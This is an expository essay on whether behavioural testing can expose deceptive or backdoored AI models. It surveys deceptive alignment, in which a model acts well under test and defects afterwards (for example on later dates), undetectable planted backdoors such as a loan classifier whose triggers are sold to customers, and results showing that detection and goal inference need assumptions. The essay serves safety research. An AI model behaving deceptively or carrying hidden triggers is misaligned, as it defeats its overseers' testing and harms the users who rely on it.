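# Can behaviour alone reveal a deceptive model? Limits from learning theory and cryptography

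## Hypotheses, tests and the kinds of access a tester can have

In behavioural testing, a tester gives a machine-learning model inputs, reads its answers, and infers from them how the model will act in use. Suppose two language models have the same training data. The honest model answers every question truthfully. The conditional model answers falsely if a question contains a date later than any in its training data, and truthfully otherwise. A tester who asks both models ten thousand questions without such a date gets the same answers from both, and asking ten million would not distinguish them.

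Two branches of mathematics apply to the tester's problem. Learning theory studies what anyone can conclude from a finite number of examples about the rule that produced them. Cryptography studies what people with limited computing time cannot find out, even when they have all the relevant information. The work comes partly from AI safety researchers, who worry that a capable model might behave well under test and badly afterwards, and partly from cryptographers, who worry about customers buying models from suppliers they have no reason to trust.

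In learning theory, a hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs that a trained model might implement. Theorists usually simplify by treating each input as a string of n bits and each output as a single bit, such as "approve" or "decline". A language model that samples its answers at random counts as a function once someone fixes the random numbers. The training inputs come from a probability distribution D, called the training distribution. An aligned hypothesis does what its developers intend. A deceptive hypothesis behaves like an aligned one during training and testing but defects on some other inputs. Defection is the unwanted behaviour, here the false answer.

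*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a model might arise without anyone planting the deception. The paper considers a trained model that searches for outputs scoring well on an internal objective, which differs from the objective that training rewards. Suppose the internal objective extends beyond the next training update, and the model represents that low scores lead to modification and that modification will eventually end. Producing the rewarded outputs for now then serves the internal objective. The paper calls this deceptive alignment. In its toy example, a robot on a three-by-three grid runs five times and is updated only after the first two runs. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the internal objective favours corner B. A robot that goes to B during training is corrected and reaches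 B only once in all, whereas one that goes to A in the first two runs can go to B in the remaining three.

Deceptive alignment concerns what happens inside a model, whereas a deceptive hypothesis is only a function. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system runs an internal search depends on its structure, not its input-output behaviour. A plain mistake can also look much the same as deception from outside. In another of their examples, an agent is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for red things instead, in which case it will go wrong in a maze with blue doors without concealing anything.

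A backdoor, by contrast, has an author. It is a change to a model that alters its output on certain inputs, the triggers, and almost nowhere else. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate. The firm, however, can tell a paying customer which low-order digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. In their formal version the author keeps a secret key, and the key turns an ordinary input into a nearby trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a sparer definition, with no key and no requirement that triggers lie close to ordinary inputs. Write f for the clean function, g for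 the backdoored one and t for the trigger. Then g must satisfy

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but g(t) ≠ f(t).

ε (epsilon) is the probability that a random input from the stated distribution is a trigger or, in this definition, an upper bound on that probability. It depends on both the model and the distribution. If one test question in a million has a late date, the conditional model's ε is one in a million during testing. Some years after release, when nearly every question has a late date, its ε is close to 1.

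Calling an input a "trigger" also requires a model to compare against. For a planted backdoor, this is the clean model. For deceptive alignment, Christiano and colleagues instead use an imagined, fully cooperative model. A later section covers whether theorems about planted backdoors still hold with this substitution.

### Learning from examples

The standard account of learning from examples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learning algorithm receives random inputs from a distribution D, all labelled by the same unknown function from a known class. It must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error on fresh inputs from D is at most α. This guarantee must hold for every function in the class and every distribution D.

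Suppose an alarm sounds at and above some unknown temperature. A simple learner sets its threshold at the lowest temperature in its examples at which the alarm sounded, so it errs only on temperatures between the true threshold and its own. Its error rate can exceed 1 per cent only if no example fell in the range just above the true threshold that contains 1 per cent of the probability. With 500 examples, the chance of this is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 per cent. The learner is therefore probably (99.3 per cent) approximately (to within 1 per cent) correct.

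PAC learning is a weaker requirement than identifiability, which means that unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible hypothesis or goal. A PAC learner may be wrong on inputs that rarely occur under the distribution D, and its guarantee does not hold when inputs come from a different distribution. Both limits matter for deception because a trigger can be rare under D or never occur under it.

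The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can label that set in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A threshold function labels points to the left of the threshold 0 and points to the right 1, so it can give a single point either label, but it cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

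Intervals, which assign 1 to everything between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere, have VC dimension 2. An interval can cover both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it cannot cover the outer two of three points without also covering the middle one.

The VC dimension of a class is different from the number of functions in it or the number of adjustable parameters. The class of sine waves with one adjustable frequency, read as 1 where the wave is positive and 0 elsewhere, can shatter sets of any size, so its VC dimension is infinite. Christiano and colleagues consider the class of functions on n-bit strings that equal 1 on exactly one string. This class contains 2ⁿ functions but has VC dimension 1, because no function in it assigns 1 to two strings.

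### What limited computation can tell apart

So far the tester has had unlimited computing time. Cryptographers limit it according to how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input or, more generally, a parameter that sets the size of the problem. A procedure runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. For n = 100, a procedure with n³ steps takes a million, whereas trying every 100-bit string takes about 10³⁰. From here on, "efficient" means polynomial-time, and an efficient procedure may use randomness.

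Suppose a tester receives a model that came either from an honest training process or from one that plants backdoors. The tester's distinguishing advantage is the difference between the rates at which the test flags models from the two processes. A test that flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse polynomial. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

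The advantage has to be negligible because even a small fixed advantage adds up over repeated tests. A tester who judges each model correctly 51 per cent of the time, and can draw 10,000 independent models from the same source, will identify the source correctly by majority vote about 98 per cent of the time. A negligible advantage stays negligible under any polynomial number of repetitions.

Two processes are statistically indistinguishable if no test, even one with unlimited time, has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. They are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test does. These notions can differ greatly. For example, a generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a tester with unlimited time could list all its outputs and tell them from truly random strings almost without error. But if the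 generator is good, no efficient tester does much better than guessing.

Both notions compare processes, not individual models. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as undetectable relative to a particular honest training procedure if the models that the backdooring procedure returns are indistinguishable from those that the honest one returns. The definition concerns what happens as n grows, so it gives no direct figure for a network of a given size.

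Most of the hardness results in this field depend on one-way functions. A function is one-way if anyone can compute it efficiently, but no efficient procedure, given the output for a random input, can find any input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, because multiplication is fast and nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question, a major open problem in computer science. Cryptographers therefore assume that they exist and use them to build other tools, including digital signatures and functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

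A cryptographic theorem about backdoors thus has the form "if this problem is hard, no efficient tester succeeds". The proof typically assumes that an efficient tester does succeed, then uses that tester to build a fast method for solving the problem, which is widely believed to be hard.

### Three kinds of access

With black-box access, the tester can only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the full description of the model, which for a neural network means its weights and how its units connect. Training-process access adds the model's history: the data, code, random numbers and intermediate versions. Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the power of whoever is looking for the backdoor, and they note that much of the earlier literature applied the terms to the attacker.

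Many actual tests give the tester less than black-box access. A customer may see only a model's average score on a benchmark, and Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker kind of undetectability for that situation. Someone who checks random inputs from D also has less access than a tester who can choose each question based on the previous answers. In the date example, the first would sample a month's customer queries, while the second could deliberately type in the year 2050.

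A tester's access to a model is separate from its computing power. A black-box tester with unlimited time could query the model on every n-bit string and record the whole function. An efficient white-box tester has a complete description of the same function but may still be unable to work out what it does on some input nobody has thought of. The extreme case is obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing the function it computes.

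White-box access also doesn't include information about how a model got its weights. Two training runs could produce identical weights, one by accident and one by design, and a tester could tell them apart only from the records of the runs. Such records often exist for models that nobody set out to corrupt. Christiano and colleagues note that someone looking for deceptive alignment could use the whole training process, including the training data.

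### Five questions about a suspect model

The question "Can testing reveal a backdoor?" combines several questions. Their answers differ, sometimes for the same model and tester, and later sections discuss each question separately.

1. Is this model backdoored? The tester holds a model, has no suspicious input to go on, and must say whether it came from the honest process or the other one.
2. Can the tester find a trigger? Here the tester must produce an actual input on which the model departs from the clean one.
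3. Is this given input a trigger? The model is in use, an input has arrived, and a monitor must accept or reject it. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions defendable if some monitor can do this reliably.
4. Can the tester get a safe output anyway? Mitigation, as this goes by, means producing safe outputs from a possibly backdoored model without deciding whether it has a backdoor.
5. Can the tester reconstruct the trigger condition? This calls for a rule that covers all the triggers, such as "any date later than the training data".

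A monitor facing the third question has an advantage over a searcher facing the second, because anyone using the backdoor must supply the trigger. An operator of the conditional model can mitigate the backdoor by stripping dates from all incoming questions, even without suspecting that dates matter. A tester might establish that a model came from a dishonest supplier, say from a leaked email, without knowing what triggers the backdoor.

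Finding one trigger may not reveal the full condition that sets off the false answers. If a tester finds that the conditional model answers falsely when a question is dated 3 March 2051, the condition might be the year, the day of the week, or that date combined with the topic. A filter built on the wrong guess would miss other triggers. The tester also needs a way to recognise an answer as abnormal. For a factual question, the tester can look up the truth. For a loan application, the bank may have no clean classifier to compare with, and a single surprising approval could be caused by the backdoor or be an ordinary error by a model that is usually right.

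## When data cannot separate two hypotheses

Two hypotheses agree exactly on a distribution D if they give the same output on every input that has positive probability under D. They agree up to ε if their outputs differ on a random input from D with probability at most ε. The honest and conditional models agree exactly on questions without late dates.

Statisticians call two hypotheses observationally equivalent if every possible set of observations is equally probable under both. Two hypotheses that agree exactly on D are observationally equivalent for anyone who sees only labelled samples from D. Agreement up to ε is weaker, because a large enough sample will probably include an input on which the two hypotheses differ. A later section discusses how large the sample must be.

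### Counting the functions that fit

A function that maps 20 bits to a single bit has 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose the first bit is 0 in every training input, perhaps because it is 1 only when the system is in use and the developers train it only beforehand. Even if the training data contain all 524,288 such inputs with correct labels, the other 524,288 remain unlabelled. Each of those can be assigned either 0 or 1, so 2^524,288 functions fit the training data perfectly. One of them is the intended function, and another is wrong on every input that begins with 1.

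More data from the same distribution would not reduce the number of fitting functions, since every further example repeats an input that already has a label. The existing labels also don't help predict the label of any unseen input, because exactly half of the fitting functions assign it a 1. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) summarises them as showing that no single algorithm can solve all problems well without strong assumptions.

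A learner that memorises the labelled half and answers wrongly on the rest still satisfies a PAC guarantee, because the guarantee limits only the average error on D, and the learner's error there is zero. An error rate of 1 per cent could mean mistakes scattered evenly across loan applications, or a wrong answer to every application from one small town that supplies 1 per cent of them.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of language models. Each hypothesis specifies how a model responds to every possible interaction history, and the response may also depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Any test covers a finite set of histories. If two hypotheses give the same response probabilities on all of those histories, under every signal that occurs during testing, then every transcript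 is equally probable under both, because its probability depends only on the evaluator's questions and the model's responses. No analysis of the transcripts can then distinguish the hypotheses better than guessing. The theorem assumes that such a pair of hypotheses exists, and Santos-Grueiro calls the result illustrative and says it does not establish a universal impossibility.

The same paper bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that the model's observations carry about which situation it is in, with both equally likely beforehand. The probability of any given action can then differ between the two situations by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Making tests resemble ordinary use therefore limits deception on average, but it does little against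 a trigger that appears once in a million uses. Such a trigger adds almost nothing to I, so the bound still allows the model to defect when the trigger appears.

### Which functions the class contains

The counting example allowed every function from inputs to outputs. In a narrower class, a few examples can determine the whole function. One such class is the polynomials of degree at most 10 over a field of 101 elements (the numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic done modulo 101). The difference between two such polynomials also has degree at most 10. Because 101 is prime, this difference is zero on at most 10 inputs, unless it is zero everywhere. Two distinct polynomials in the class therefore agree on at most 10 of the 101 inputs, so the outputs for any 11 inputs determine the polynomial. For example, someone who has seen only the outputs for inputs 0 to 10 can work out the output for 100.

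We can enlarge the class by adding every function that equals one of these polynomials except at a single input c. There are 101 choices of c and 100 wrong outputs for each, so the class becomes 10,101 times as large, growing from about 10²² functions to about 10²⁶. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁰² possible functions. Yet 11 examples are no longer enough to identify the function, and neither are 100. If 100 of the 101 outputs match a polynomial, the function could be that polynomial or any of the 100 functions that differ from it only at the remaining input.

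"Aligned, except when c" is a hypothesis of this kind. A neural network that can compute an aligned function and recognise the condition c needs only a few more units to switch between two behaviours. A language model that can read dates can therefore represent "aligned, except on certain dates". A later section covers whether ordinary training would find such a function.

A class with exceptions can still be easy to learn in the PAC sense. The functions that equal 1 on exactly one n-bit string have VC dimension 1, as noted earlier. A learner can output 0 everywhere until it meets the special string, and it will be nearly right under any distribution that rarely produces that string. It has then learned the function approximately without finding the exception. (VC dimension has a more direct use when a defender must judge a particular input, which also comes later.)

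### Breaking the tie with simplicity

If the conditional hypothesis is more complicated than the aligned one, a learner that prefers simpler hypotheses will favour the aligned one, but this preference comes entirely from the prior. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the data under each. For observationally equivalent hypotheses this ratio is 1, so the data leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every additional bit in its shortest description, and that stating the condition takes 20 bits. The odds then favour the aligned hypothesis by about a million to one, both before training and after any amount of training data.

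These odds are also for one particular condition. A simplicity prior can make each trigger very unlikely and still leave a fair chance that the model has one. About a million conditions have 20-bit descriptions, and if most never arose in training, their combined prior probability could be close to that of the unconditional hypothesis.

So the prior needs its own justification. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* offers one based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible, but the problems people want solved share a great deal of structure, and the paper argues that the biases of neural networks suit these problems well. This is a good reason not to treat the 2^524,288 functions as equally likely. It gives less reason to rule out rare exceptions, because the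 evidence that networks have the right biases is their success on ordinary problems, and a deceptive hypothesis would do just as well on those.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and some researchers cite it to explain why deep networks generalise. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some bias towards simplicity. After finding such a bias in neural networks, one still has to show that what is simple for the network is what the developers wanted.

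Aligned behaviour may well not be the simplest solution, because human values involve many edge cases and fine distinctions, and a cruder goal could be easier to describe. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can then settle on a simpler, misaligned solution even where the data uniquely specify aligned behaviour for a learner that fits them perfectly. Identifiability would not be enough in that case, because real training stops short of a perfect fit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats training's inductive biases as decisive. It rates the pathway to deceptive alignment it describes as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on those biases and on how developers deploy the model.

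### Equal test scores, different models

By 2020 there was good evidence that standard training can leave hypotheses tied, and that something as arbitrary as a random seed can determine which one the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

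Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days for which a patient is infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the transmission rate minus one divided by the infectious period, and early case counts can only be used to estimate this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infectious period gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period, so both versions fit the early weeks equally well. But in a population with no prior immunity, the first predicts that about 30 per cent of people will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts between 4 and 5 per cent. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would help to separate the two, but more precise case counts from the same weeks would not.

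D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. When the brightness was altered instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

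Two models can be equally accurate without giving the same answers. Any two of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16 per cent of the ordinary test images, so a tester could have told them apart by comparing their answers image by image. The experiment shows that an average score leaves a great deal about a model undetermined, but it does not show the same of behaviour as a whole.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) came closer to exact agreement. Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string had either properly nested brackets or unequal numbers of opening and closing ones, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. Li and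 colleagues then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, so the two rules give different answers. Some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule.

On unfamiliar inputs, a third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These models cannot have used that rule on the training distribution, where it misclassifies half of the negative examples, so they switched rules between familiar and unfamiliar inputs although nobody had deliberately trained them to. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the bracket rule early in training and that later training suppressed it only on the inputs that training covered.

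In the study, the simplicity prior also favoured different rules in different architectures. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small and is often credited with favouring simple solutions, pushed models with one or three layers towards counting and models with two layers towards nesting. Li and colleagues could often use only a model's attention patterns on ordinary strings (how strongly it weighted each bracket) to predict which rule it would follow. This white-box evidence separated models whose answers on those strings were almost identical.

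Seeds do not always matter so much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training went much the same way across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. This suggests that training is reproducible, but comparing the runs would not expose an exception that they all shared.

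A developer could train many copies of a model and keep the one that does best on a stress test, but that copy may be ordinary on a second test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested a similar approach with certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that small changes cannot alter the output. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between robustness on one test set and on a second was at least 96.6 per cent. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was weak.

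### Backdoors and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that searching the training data for signs of tampering runs into the same ambiguity as testing the model. In the attacks they study, someone adds a trigger to a small share of the training examples so that a model trained on them associates the trigger with a chosen label. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so every altered picture was still a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained classifier more likely to label it "cat".

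They also found a trigger in the unaltered ImageNet data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier label the whole picture "tennis ball". They conclude that nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from any other feature that helps predict a label, unless we assume something about what natural images look like. They support this with examples and do not prove it, but the examples are convincing because the planted hat and the natural tennis ball work in the same way.

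Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how common assumptions fail. Some defences assume that altered examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that do not. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false for a trigger such as a hat. The method Khaddaj and colleagues propose assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, the one for which each additional example changes the model's output most. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

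*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes the same difficulty in practice. Clean models often developed "natural Trojans" by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these just like planted triggers. Finding one reveals a real weakness but does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

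Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their setting, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples with examples from a backdoored distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the replacement happened. Pichler and colleagues also consider a much better-informed detector that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number of possible examples is infinite, for every such detector there is some pair of clean and backdoored distributions on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the two distributions barely overlap. A detector that receives the model instead of the training set cannot do better, because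 anyone with the training set could train the model.

To see why, suppose that clean examples are drawn evenly from all possible images, and backdoored ones from a secret thousandth of them. If the detector doesn't have the secret set, both samples look like lists of random images, and it can tell them apart only because draws from a smaller set repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only once the number of examples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set. For an error rate of 10 per cent, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples in the format of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten.

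They also prove that detection is possible when an example can take only a few values. With ten possible values and an attacker who replaces a tenth of the data, their formula shows that about 27,000 training examples are enough for the same error rate, again if the detector knows the clean distribution.

The enormous figures arise because the detector must work for any clean data, even pure noise, and against an attacker who chooses the backdoor after studying the detector. Real photographs are far from noise. The theorem also does not provide one backdoor that defeats every detector, and a detector that knows the backdoored distribution can do well. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in particular settings, and conclude that a detector's designers must state what they assume about the data or the attack. They also show that if the permitted distributions let a PAC learner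 tell unfamiliar data from familiar data, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows the attack in advance. Restricting the distributions helps here, as restricting the functions to polynomials helped earlier.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) states the assumptions behind its detector. An authority checks a provider's model against a pool of reference models that it creates itself. The paper assumes that backdoored inputs differ in distribution from clean ones, but concedes that they can differ in endlessly many ways and that its experiments could cover only some of them. It also tests an attack designed to evade the detector, but cannot rule out a better one. The method does not work for a provider that trains on private data, because the authority cannot build the reference pool.

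## Inferring a goal from behaviour

A tester who knew a model's goal could predict what it would do on untested inputs, much as someone who knows that a chess player wants to win can often predict the player's next move in an unfamiliar position. But the tester would first have to infer the goal from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits many goals.

Researchers study this problem with Markov decision processes, in which an agent is in one of several states and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a larger expected total reward. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

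Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function behind a policy. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that a controller is minimising.

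### Three rooms and many rewards

Suppose a robot is in a row of three rooms. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays. Observers see that it always moves right until it reaches room 3 and then stays there. With a discount factor of 0.5, one explanation is that it receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room 3 and 0 for every other step.

A constant reward fits the behaviour equally well, because every policy is optimal when every step gives the same reward. Multiplying the first reward function by 10, or adding 5 to the reward at every step, doesn't change the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

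Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a less obvious change, now called potential shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If room 2 has potential 4 and the other two rooms have potential 0, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
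|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Room 2 to room 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Room 3 to room 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Room 3 to room 3 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the shaped rewards is still to go to room 3 and stay there, even though the rewards seem to describe a robot that wants to enter room 2. The robot earns 2 points for entering room 2, but then loses points whether it stays or leaves. Over a whole route, the potential of each later room is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only the potential of the starting room remains, and the robot cannot change where it started.

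Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, rescaling is the only other change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve it.

Other rewards fit the robot's behaviour only in this building. Suppose the robot also gets half a point for each step that ends in room 2. It still goes to room 3, where the reward is larger. But if someone locks the door between rooms 2 and 3, a robot in room 1 that is rewarded only for room 3 gains nothing by moving, whereas one also rewarded for room 2 will go there. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental because a further experiment can remove it, unlike the ambiguity from a constant reward or rescaling, which they call representational.

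### Rational, anti-rational and indifferent agents

All these explanations assume that the robot is good at achieving its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational or full of biases. Behaviour reveals only the policy that the reward function and planner produce together, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

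Three simple pairs of planner and reward function fit whatever the agent does. In the first, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for what the agent does and 0 for anything else. In the second, the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for what the agent does and 0 for anything else. In the third, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. The robot may therefore be trying to reach room 3 and planning well, trying to avoid room 3 and planning as badly as possible, or walking right by a fixed rule with no goal.

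A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a fitting pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But adding a few instructions to a program for the policy is enough to produce any of the three simple pairs, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both signs of any other pair also takes only a short instruction, so a pair containing a person's real preferences is about as simple as one containing their exact opposite.

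"About equally" allows for a constant that depends on the programming language, and the result would fail in a language designed to describe the intended pair in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the three simple ones, though the argument about reversed signs does not depend on this. Their evidence for the conjecture is that a realistic planner must specify the strength of every human bias. For example, an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

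Observing the agent in more environments need not help, because the original pair and its reversal act alike in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences must add what they call normative assumptions, about what agents tend to want or how well they plan. It is reasonable to assume that a language model that completes difficult tasks plans competently towards some goal, but this remains an assumption because the transcripts fit a reversed pair just as well.

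### What each kind of data leaves open

Even when the planner is known, some kinds of data narrow down the reward more than others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of each kind. The kinds it covers include policies and a person's comparisons between two runs of an agent, a common source of data for training AI systems.

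| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in that environment |
| A noisy policy that takes better actions more often | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and any change to steps that no run can reach |
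| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least those for noisy comparisons of complete runs, plus positive rescaling |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person who chooses one run over another 73 per cent of the time values it one unit more. If the person always chose the run they valued more, their choices would reveal only the order of the runs. These results depend on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

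Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. For finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, all the sources in the table are good enough except error-free comparisons. These can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent that knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C cannot tell whether to accept a gamble between A and C in place of B.

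Ambiguity about a model's reward function can be harmless in training but serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability during training. Rewards for X and Y of 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or −99 and 101 all have the same average, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the action always leads to X after release, its expected reward is 1, 0 or −99, depending on the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward function learned from behaviour may give an action any expected reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

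Comparisons avoid this problem, because a person can compare a run that ended in X with one that ended in Y. But comparisons reveal the goals of whoever makes them. To learn a model's goal this way, a tester would have to ask the model for the comparisons, and a deceptive model could give the answers the tester hopes for.

### Experiments that narrow down the goal

If testers can choose the environments, they can recover much more. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set every transition probability and an agent whose reward depends only on the state it enters. In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates for the best state, and similar experiments find the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in a state and a gamble between the best and worst states.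 The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches, which gives the value of that state relative to the best and worst.

The second stage can test all the remaining states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε here is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30 experiments are enough. The result identifies the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the true reward is constant.

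Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such complete control in practice. They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When they used a single maze, the largest error in any square's inferred value averaged more than 5 points, even for the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used multiple tasks to generalise to new ones.

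Cao and colleagues studied agents that choose at random but favour better actions, with a known amount of randomness. For any policy of this kind and any choice of long-term values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both. Knowing the policy therefore still leaves one unknown number per state. In the three-room example, three actions in each of three rooms give nine unknown rewards. Because the probabilities in each room add up to one, the policy fixes only six independent numbers, which leaves three unknowns. Observers cannot tell how much the agent chooses an action for its immediate reward and how much for the states it leads to.

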